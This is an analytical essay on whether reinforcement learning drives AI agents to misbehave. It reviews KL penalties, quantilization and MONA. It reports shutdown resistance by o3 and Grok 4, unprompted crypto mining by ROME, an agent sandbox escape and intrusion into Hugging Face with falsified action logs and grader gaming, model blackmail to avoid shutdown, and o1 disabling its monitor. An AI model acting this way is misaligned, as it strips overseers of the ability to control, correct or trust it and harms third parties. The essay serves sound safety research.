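GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent moved further from human behaviour than its budget suggests. They also doubled the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20.

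The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can use a modest budget to redirect an imitator into a simple pattern unlike human behavior. It doesn't show that near-optimal plans are simple in general, since silence happened to be simple and also earned a high reward in this setup. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theorem directly. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

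### How much of the theorem applies to real models

The ideal imitator considers every program, however long it takes to run. It therefore gives substantial weight to a short program that searches all possible plans, even if no computer could ever finish the search. A neural network has limited computation and may give no appreciable probability to a plan it can't work out. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal imitator represents very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about predictors that come closer to it. This is a reason to worry about better base models, but it gives little indication of when the problem would appear.

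The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find it. If the trigger never occurs in training, the policy gradient never reinforces what the agent does after it. The model would have to generalise from other situations, or come up with a plan itself when the trigger occurred. The Mixtral agent did not have this problem, because it could practise staying silent in every conversation.

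Whether the policy's extra reward outweighs the penalty for diverging from the base model depends on the length of the task. Suppose that Δ is 1,000 bits, an invented figure that limits the divergence to 693 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalty is at most about 69 units of reward. If the policy earns an extra 0.4 at each step, as removing the form did compared with fixing the fault, it offsets the penalty within about 174 steps. A chatbot that answers one question would never earn enough to do this, but an agent that works for months could, because the extra reward accumulates and the penalty for switching applies only once.

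The period the budget covers matters for the same reason. The theorem sets one budget for the agent's whole lifetime. A limit of 10 nats per conversation would rule out a 693-nat departure within any single conversation. But a permanent agent that is allowed 10 nats per 256 tokens, and can carry over what it doesn't use, would have enough for that departure after about 18,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

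"RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" stated in October 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained by reward with a KL penalty for straying from the base model. That is no longer a safe assumption. The published training objective for DeepSeek-R1 includes the penalty, but DAPO, an open recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, omits it because a model learning to reason at length may need to move far from its starting point. Leading companies publish too little about their 2026 models to establish how common the penalty still is.

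The penalty also has a more basic weakness. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object that distance from the base model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. An agent could move far from the base model by changing the tone of everything it writes, while a single destructive command might add very little to the penalty. The researchers add that developers can't easily set the penalty's strength if they can't detect the reward hacking it should prevent.

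### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but measuring it against a different imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. This "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates, and assigns each action the lowest probability that the action has under any of them. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

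Suppose that two equally plausible hypotheses describe the employees:

| | Fix the fault | Apologise | Remove the form | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Hypothesis B | 60% | 35% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | 65% | 32.5% | 2.5% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% |

If hypothesis A is correct, the ordinary average assigns removal a 2.5 per cent probability, which the agent can amplify, while the pessimistic imitator assigns it zero. More generally, as long as the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A policy within some KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the people. The designers can make the set as likely as they want to keep the correct hypothesis by letting in less plausible ones, but a larger set produces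 more disagreement and more requests for help.

Requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite. But a probability that falls as *t*^(−0.4), for example, would satisfy this condition and still produce about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Someone has to be available to answer them, or the agent must sometimes do nothing.

No one can yet run this imitator, because it needs the same impossible sum over programs as the ordinary one. A group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the group covers every important hypothesis. The models might all share the same mistake, in which case comparing them would not reveal it.

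### Choosing from the better actions

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, which limits how hard a system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a system that takes a distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top few per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 per cent.

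In the complaints example, the top 10 per cent of the base model's actions consists of removing the form, which makes up 1 percentage point, and fixing the fault, which makes up the other 9. The 0.1-quantilizer therefore removes the form 10 per cent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer removes it every time.

A *q*-quantilizer takes no action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times as high, provided that no action has a negative cost. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/*q*) nats, or 2.3 nats when *q* is 0.1. Unlike a KL penalty, quantilization limits each action separately, so even a very large reward can't make an action more frequent than its limit allows. But if the base model imitates people badly and sometimes takes actions they never would, the quantilizer can make those actions more frequent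 too.

The guarantee also weakens when the system makes many decisions. Choosing separately at each of 20 steps with *q* at 0.1 could make a particular sequence 10²⁰ times more likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions under an assumption about how harm arises, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

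Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. Agents trained to maximise those rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks. A car stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish, a hopping robot leaned forward until it fell, and a pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which learned from the higher-scoring human demonstrations, outperformed these agents on every task by the designer's intended measure.

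A 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate the distribution that the guarantee describes.

### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

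MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method from Google DeepMind that changes the reward instead of limiting how far the model moves from a base model. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must give this score without seeing what the action led to.

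This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. In the earlier calculation about taking control, an agent with γ at 0 gains nothing from preparing an attempt whose reward comes later, so it would prepare one only if the overseer approved of the preparations. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current score, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

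The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In a programming task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a problem and then code that had to pass them. The researchers first instructed it to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so poor code earned high rewards. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw.

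Another task involved invented loan applications. The model first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the summary. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor rarely caught this. The MONA model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

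The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the box fall, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examines released data in which ordinary training led to this reward hack in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA led to none. The MONA agent did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time.

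These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's score. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan application and used the result as the score, the agent learned to influence the copy's decision, and the hidden signals came back. The method is therefore hard to combine with the rewards now common in coding and mathematics, which measure whether the work succeeded.

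MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. The method will also miss good strategies that no overseer would recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert players at first and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still find and fix those systems' reward hacks. They also note that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons unrelated to its training by reward.

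The method's usefulness may depend on the quality of the overseer. In the camera experiments, the original overseer's scores came from a policy already known to behave well, which developers would not have for a new task. Heath replaced this overseer with models that had learned to predict intended and hacked behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward in the tests, but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this mainly to very short training, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to discover the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer would keep a more capable agent safe.

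## What happened when language models were rewarded for acting

The MONA experiments changed only the reward and kept the model and tasks the same, so the researchers could attribute the difference in reward hacking to the reward. Evidence about larger systems is rarely this clear. Ideally, researchers would train only one of two copies of a model by reward, then give both the same instructions, tools and barriers. Much of the evidence instead comes from small models, tests of finished products and unplanned incidents, and it usually has possible explanations other than reward.

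### A habit that reward amplified

Developers who train a model on human preferences usually ask people to compare answers the model wrote and record which is better, but not why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) examines what happens when a model's better answers also share an irrelevant feature.

Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond to prompts containing "can you" by imitating either good answers that used the word "AI" or poor answers that did not. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the worse one did in 0.12 per cent. The pattern was similar with human raters, at 36 and 1.3 per cent.

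When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79 per cent of the time. But a reward model trained on the comparisons gave answers with the word an average score of 5.84, and similar answers without it 5.23. The researchers then used the comparisons in three ways.

| Method | What it does | Answers with "AI" before | Answers with "AI" after |
|---|---|---|---|
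| PPO, a policy-gradient method | Changes the weights to raise the reward model's score | 19% | 100% |
| DPO | Changes the weights directly from the comparisons | 19% | 100% |
| Best of 16 | Leaves the weights alone and picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers | 20% | 60% |

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a small difference in reward can have such a large effect. If β were 0.1, as in the complaints example, a difference of 0.61 would multiply the odds of using the word by about 450, enough to raise the rate from 19 per cent to about 99 per cent. The training objective did include a KL penalty, but if the rate were the same for every prompt, using the word every time would add only about 1.6 nats of KL divergence per answer.

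Hahm and colleagues tested the explanation directly. When they made the answers with and without the word equally good, picking the highest-scoring answer no longer made the word more common. When they restored the difference in quality but used outside reward models with no bias towards the word, it became more common again. So the word had spread because the answers containing it were better. Picking the highest-scoring answer also amplified nine other biases that the researchers had planted, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola, and text about self-preservation and acquiring resources.

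This is good evidence that reward can turn an occasional habit into a constant one, but not that reward created the habit, because the researchers had first trained the model to imitate examples of it. The word "tampering" also suggests a plan, but the model could have behaved this way without one. The experiment did not include a comparison with a model that had picked up such a link between quality and bias on its own. The biases about self-preservation also concerned what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have acted to stop anyone from switching it off.

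Further training by reward may not remove such habits. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted for language models some simple grid tasks from earlier safety research, and found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' reward hacking. The paper attributes this to capable models optimising an imperfect measure of what people want, more than to any particular training choice. The result is to be expected if the flawed measure is also the reward, since training then does not penalise the hack.

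### Shutdown tests on finished models

Palisade Research, an independent laboratory, tested whether models would let people switch them off. It gave each model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when nothing told it to comply. When told to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered with the script in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions. In October 2025, Palisade made the instruction clearer and stated that it overrode all others. Resistance fell in most models but did not disappear, and Grok 4 still interfered with the script about 90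 per cent of the time. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

Palisade's researchers suggested that reinforcement learning on maths and coding might be partly responsible, because rewarding correct final answers may teach a model to work around obstacles. This is plausible, because a shutdown script is an obstacle to finishing a set of maths problems, and Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more inclined during reinforcement learning to do what it believed the grader rewarded.

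Palisade tested finished products from several companies, which differ in their data, safety training and much else. Chin takes the differences between companies as a sign that training choices matter. They probably do, but we can't tell from this comparison which choices mattered. Anthropic and Google also train their models by reward, so their more obedient models can't serve as a comparison group trained without reward. A better test would run the same script on versions of o3 saved before and during its reinforcement learning. The clearest result within a single model came from changing the instructions. Adding one sentence reduced the number of runs in which o3 resisted from 79 to 7, with no change to its weights.

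*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve other models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist it when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. A model that disables a script so that it can finish its maths problems is evidence for the first claim but has little bearing on the second.

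### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

The training of ROME, an open-source programming agent, led to an incident that no one had set up as a test. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

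ROME's developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred over several training runs, and when the developers checked their reinforcement learning records, they found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic. In the most serious case, ROME opened a connection to an outside address that could have let someone bypass the firewall and reach the server. It also diverted processors from training to cryptocurrency mining. The developers say that no prompt requested any of this and that the tasks did not require it.

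The ROME paper calls the model's cryptocurrency mining and outside connection "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The evidence that ROME started these actions is fairly good, since the firewall and training records match. The evidence that they were instrumental is much weaker. An action is instrumental if it helps achieve another goal, and ROME's reward came from tests of its software. Mining a coin does not help a program pass its tests, and the paper doesn't explain how either the mining or the connection could have increased the reward.

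Reward could still have encouraged the mining by accident if the mining occurred in successful attempts, as with the deleted log file in the earlier example. Assigning credit to chunks of interaction should make such accidents rarer but would not eliminate them.

Imitation is another possible explanation. ROME had learned from more than a million records of agents at work, and its developers had drawn some of the tasks from conversations on programmers' forums. System administrators routinely open remote connections, and people write a great deal online about mining cryptocurrency. The agent could have taken these steps because they resembled things that people do on powerful computers.

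*Let It Flow* doesn't say how many episodes there were, or how often the same model did this before reinforcement learning. The developers could have compared it with a version trained only by imitation. If they had run that version on the same tasks behind the same firewall, and it had never started mining, the case against reward would be much stronger. They focused on fixing the problem and generated examples of safe behaviour for later training. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions.

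### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two detailed accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

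The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such requests to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes meant to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

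From 8 July, agents got around this isolation through a shared service for installing software. They left each other messages there and used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, using login credentials that people had accidentally published and flaws in the company's systems. They obtained further credentials, some internal data and private code. OpenAI says the intrusion did not affect its own customers' data.

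OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual safeguards.

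How common the behaviour looks depends on which agents are counted. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board, but among 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Some agents refused. A reader's comment under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes one that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

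### What the agents were after

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended flaw can't produce the flag in about 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks.

Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task without carrying out the attack. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected another model to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. METR found that OpenAI had not set up this second check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

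Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a grader that did not exist. Some tried to replace the software they had to attack with an easier version. Others tried to falsify the record of their own actions or to interfere with the grading. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scoring worked.

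OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in stolen answers, since many were already confident that their own task had no solution. METR's reading probably fits the agents that organised the attack better, because it explains why they continued after obtaining the flags. However, the records were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable and says it could not rule out deliberate deception in them.

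In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a good score, but the evaluation had no reward signal in the strict sense. OpenAI used the scores to measure the models, and the scores didn't change the models' weights or determine the agents' next actions. The agents were acting on a prediction of how someone would grade them. This fits Bengio and colleagues' expectation that a model trained by reward keeps pursuing reward when none arrives.

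The incident also goes further than the intermediate view that models such as o3 try to solve the task as the grader measures it, because many agents had concluded that their task was impossible and were working only on appearing to have solved it. But their instructions had told them that any approach except the intended one would fail. A person taking an exam under that rule might also think hard about the examiner, without caring about marks for their own sake. The incident shows that an agent can plan for days around how it expects to be graded, but not whether it values the grade in itself.

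Some of the agents' behaviour can't be explained simply by each agent maximising its own score. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own task because the results would help the others. Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little computing budget left. One recruiter argued that the volunteer had no score to lose, because it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, and that its help could save hundreds of others. This argument still depends on scores, but on those of other agents. METR attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help peers.

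### Warnings before the attack

Cohen expected that agents too weak to succeed at tampering would not try it, because people would notice and switch them off. These agents did try, and people at OpenAI noticed several times. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

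On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff rebuilt the service, closed the routes they knew about, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

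This history counts against Cohen's prediction, but it is not very reassuring about the alternative, that people will learn from weak agents' clumsy attempts. OpenAI did learn from them, but too slowly to prevent a worse attempt. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The agents may hardly have considered the people at OpenAI. At least 20 per cent of those METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent planning to keep control over the long term would presumably have worried about the people who could shut it down. These agents behaved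 more like the short-task assistant that edits a test, except that they had several days and many collaborators.

### What training had rewarded

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. To find out, OpenAI searched records of earlier reinforcement learning for similar actions and found cases where cheating had earned a reward.

In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the part of the system where the original was stored, copied the answer and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page it was using had no setting for this. It took administrator control of its environment, changed the time from there and was also rewarded.

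Impossible tasks make such rewards especially harmful. The GRPO method described earlier illustrates why, though OpenAI may have used a different method. If a model cheats and passes on one of eight attempts at a task and fails honestly on the other seven, GRPO gives the cheating attempt a weight of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. On a task with no honest solution, cheating is the only thing that training can reinforce. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

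The message board may have a similar history. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. During training in May, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the shared service asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. OpenAI believes that the habit spread from the collaboration training, where cooperation had been rewarded, and that reward then reinforced it. The research model was being trained while this earlier board was running, so its training may already have made it more likely to look for such a board.

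OpenAI also tracked how often some of these behaviours occurred during training. Cheating increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, and unauthorised probing of the environment increased during one of them. Unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

These trends could mean that reward taught the model to cheat, but they have another possible cause. Training by reward also made the model more capable and persistent, and a more capable agent finds more ways around a barrier even if it is no more inclined to look for them. The communication became more serious while its rate stayed constant, which could mean that the model grew more skilled while its inclination hardly changed.

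To separate the model's inclination to cheat from its ability to do so, OpenAI would need a second training run with the same tasks and a similar gain in ability, but no reward for cheating. Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to this design, but its model was much weaker than OpenAI's, and its tasks offered far less to exploit.

METR has proposed that outside investigators look into this question after future incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Only OpenAI has published an answer for the Hugging Face incident, and it had an interest in the outcome.

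### Weighing the explanations

Past reward is the best explanation for why so many of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found specific cheats that had earned a reward, similar behaviour became more common or more serious during training, and the agents' written reasoning was about scoring. The evidence from the other studies is weaker. Hahm and colleagues used a better control but studied a bias they had planted, Palisade did not test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and ROME's developers published no comparison.

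Imitation of human text must also have contributed. The agents' knowledge of software flaws, and probably much of their style of cooperation, came from what people had written. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the message board, which a test of hacking ability is unlikely to reward. It is less clear that human text gave the agents a motive. A model's original training text is fixed by the time reinforcement learning starts, so it can't by itself explain behaviour that increases later, although training by reward might have brought out drives that were already there.

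The best evidence that text can change a model's motives comes from another test by Anthropic, which Chin describes. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models access to the emails of an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. In a May 2026 study by Anthropic, training Claude on AI safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced its rate of blackmail in a version of this test from 65 to 19 per cent.

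Even if stories about good AI make blackmail less likely, the experiment does not show that stories about rebellious AI made it more likely in the first place, because new training can suppress a behaviour that had a different cause. A better comparison would be a model trained on text without any stories about rebellious machines. The blackmail test was also contrived, since Anthropic had deliberately removed the less harmful options. Anthropic said that it had not seen such behaviour in actual use.

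Instructions and scaffolds had large effects wherever researchers varied them. In 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal, and o1 tried to disable the system monitoring it in about 5 per cent of tests. Without the strong wording, the rate fell below 1 per cent. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and scaffold from its commercial products.

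That result is probably the strongest objection to blaming reward alone, because the same weights, with the same history of reward, behaved very differently in a different setting. It is reassuring for people who use OpenAI's products, but less reassuring about the model. OpenAI changed the instructions and the scaffold together, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered, or what the model would do under another developer's instructions. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers, though so few agents on the board might not have attacked collectively.

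OpenAI allowed some agents far more computing for their reasoning than its products do, and agents became more likely to use the message board the longer they could work. This suggests that the model tries honest methods first and turns to dishonest ones when they fail. It does not explain why the model was willing to cheat at all. An agent with no inclination to cheat would presumably have used the extra time to keep trying or to report that the task was impossible.

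Faulty containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to leave the sandbox. Containment played no part in a case from May, when an agent in a training run had permission to use the internet. When it could not find a file it needed, it tried to get the file from Hugging Face with someone else's login credential. Stronger isolation would have kept the July agents away from the company's servers, but they would still have looked for a way to cheat.

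## Whether a model trained without reward is safe

Past reward may explain why OpenAI's agents cheated, but the same models might have been unsafe without it. The conversion argument assumes that a system which only computes is harmless until someone attaches a reward. This is true of a calculator but could be false of a model that predicts people and institutions. Its forecasts could change the events they describe, it could copy aims from human text, it could contain a goal-directed search that nobody designed, or people could use its correct answers to do harm.

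### Forecasts that make themselves true

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, customers leave their money in the bank, and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is 50 per cent or more, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent.

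| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Average logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.40 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |

The forecasts of 5 and 99 per cent are both self-consistent, because each is correct once people have read it. A model scored on accuracy would do better with the forecast of 99 per cent, since a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a likely survival. If developers released several versions of the model and kept the one with the lowest loss in predicting what happened next, they would tend to keep one whose forecasts cause banks to fail. This selection would reward the model for its effects, even though the developers scored it only on accuracy.

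In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking for forecasts about an imagined world in which the model doesn't exist or has no influence. For the bank, the model would estimate the chance of failure if nobody published a forecast, say 8 per cent. Publishing this figure would make it slightly wrong but do no harm. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical essay, raises a philosophical doubt about whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself.

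The design that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 has less trouble with this objection, because its predictor does forecast the effects of its own answers. A published figure *q* is self-consistent if:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

*Q* is the predictor, *y* the event, *x* the background information, and "do" means that someone sets the figure instead of observing it. Ordinary program code then chooses among the self-consistent figures by a written rule, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. Sometimes no figure is self-consistent. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic might keep drivers at home, so that a figure of 50 per cent or more cuts the chance of a jam to 10 per cent and a lower figure raises it to 90 per cent. Every possible forecast is then wrong by at least 40 percentage points, and the code can only pick a figure whose error is close to the smallest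 possible.

### Aims copied from text

A base model may copy human drives, including self-preservation, along with human writing. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even ordinary human flaws could become dangerous in a system that communicates much faster than people and can run many copies of itself at once.

A model trained without reward could still be dangerous. To continue an email from a ruthless manager, it has to work out what the manager would do to get his way. Imitating a person who plans requires reproducing the planning, and much of the danger comes with it. If a scaffold then carries out the continuation as a series of commands, the whole program acts on the manager's aims.

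The aims that appear in a model's output depend on the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a language model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the camera is the process that collects text from the internet. The prompt fixes part of that text, and the model infers what sort of world and author would have produced it. On this view, a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts unless it was predicting an agent that would.

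Hubinger and colleagues worry most about prompts whose most likely continuation comes from another AI. They point out that a model with only human ability shouldn't be trusted if it is doing its best to act like a malicious superintelligence, just as a person doing so shouldn't be. They recommend prompts that make a human author likely, though this presumably gets harder as AI systems write more of the internet.

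The blackmail experiments described earlier do not establish how much of current models' misbehaviour comes from imitation. But leaving out the reward would not remove any misbehaviour learned by imitation.

### Search inside a predictor

Developers can't tell from low prediction loss how a model makes its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues say a good language model could be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a model of the world, an agent that tries to minimise its own loss, or a deceptive agent that predicts well while trying to gain power. They conclude that developers who know only that a model learned to predict can't safely use it for any purpose, because it might do anything on unfamiliar inputs. They still consider prediction the easiest objective to instil, because it is so simple.

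Training for accuracy can produce some search. A model that predicts a grandmaster's next move probably has to look for good moves. This search is harmless as long as the model uses it only to predict, but it becomes dangerous if the model searches over its own outputs and selects them for their effects.

Restricting a system to text does not prevent this. Suppose that an AI can only write plans for saving lives, and that human operators decide whether to carry them out. Again with invented numbers:

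| Message to the operators | Lives saved if they carry it out | Chance that they agree | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described accurately | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Plan B, described accurately | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Plan A, with its risks left out | 1,000 | 95% | 950 |

If the AI ranks plans on the assumption that the operators will carry them out, it recommends Plan A and has nothing to gain by hiding the risks. If it ranks messages by their expected results, it sends the third one. It is then an agent that acts through text, with the operators as part of its environment, though its designers may have believed they had built an adviser.

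Designers could try to remove every kind of choice, so that the system only computes probabilities. But a system that can't choose which line of thought to follow next may never become very good at difficult questions. It would be safe because it could do little, and its designers would have a strong reason to let it make some choices again.

### Misuse of correct answers

A model that has no aims and gives only true answers can also be dangerous, because people can use it to do harm. They can ask it for the design of a weapon or a way to infiltrate a government's computers. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack.

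The need for human direction limits the danger of misuse, because one person can supervise only so many systems, and people who work together on an attack leave traces that investigators can follow. But misuse requires only a capable model, so it could become catastrophic before anyone builds an agent that plans well. A computing system can therefore be unsafe even if it has no aims.

### Separating facts from reported claims

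The most developed attempt to secure the premise is LawZero's Scientist AI, a predictor designed to be indifferent to the effects of its answers. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the formal case for Scientist AI as a response to systems that become goal-directed without being noticed. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compared such a predictor to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without favoring any outcome.

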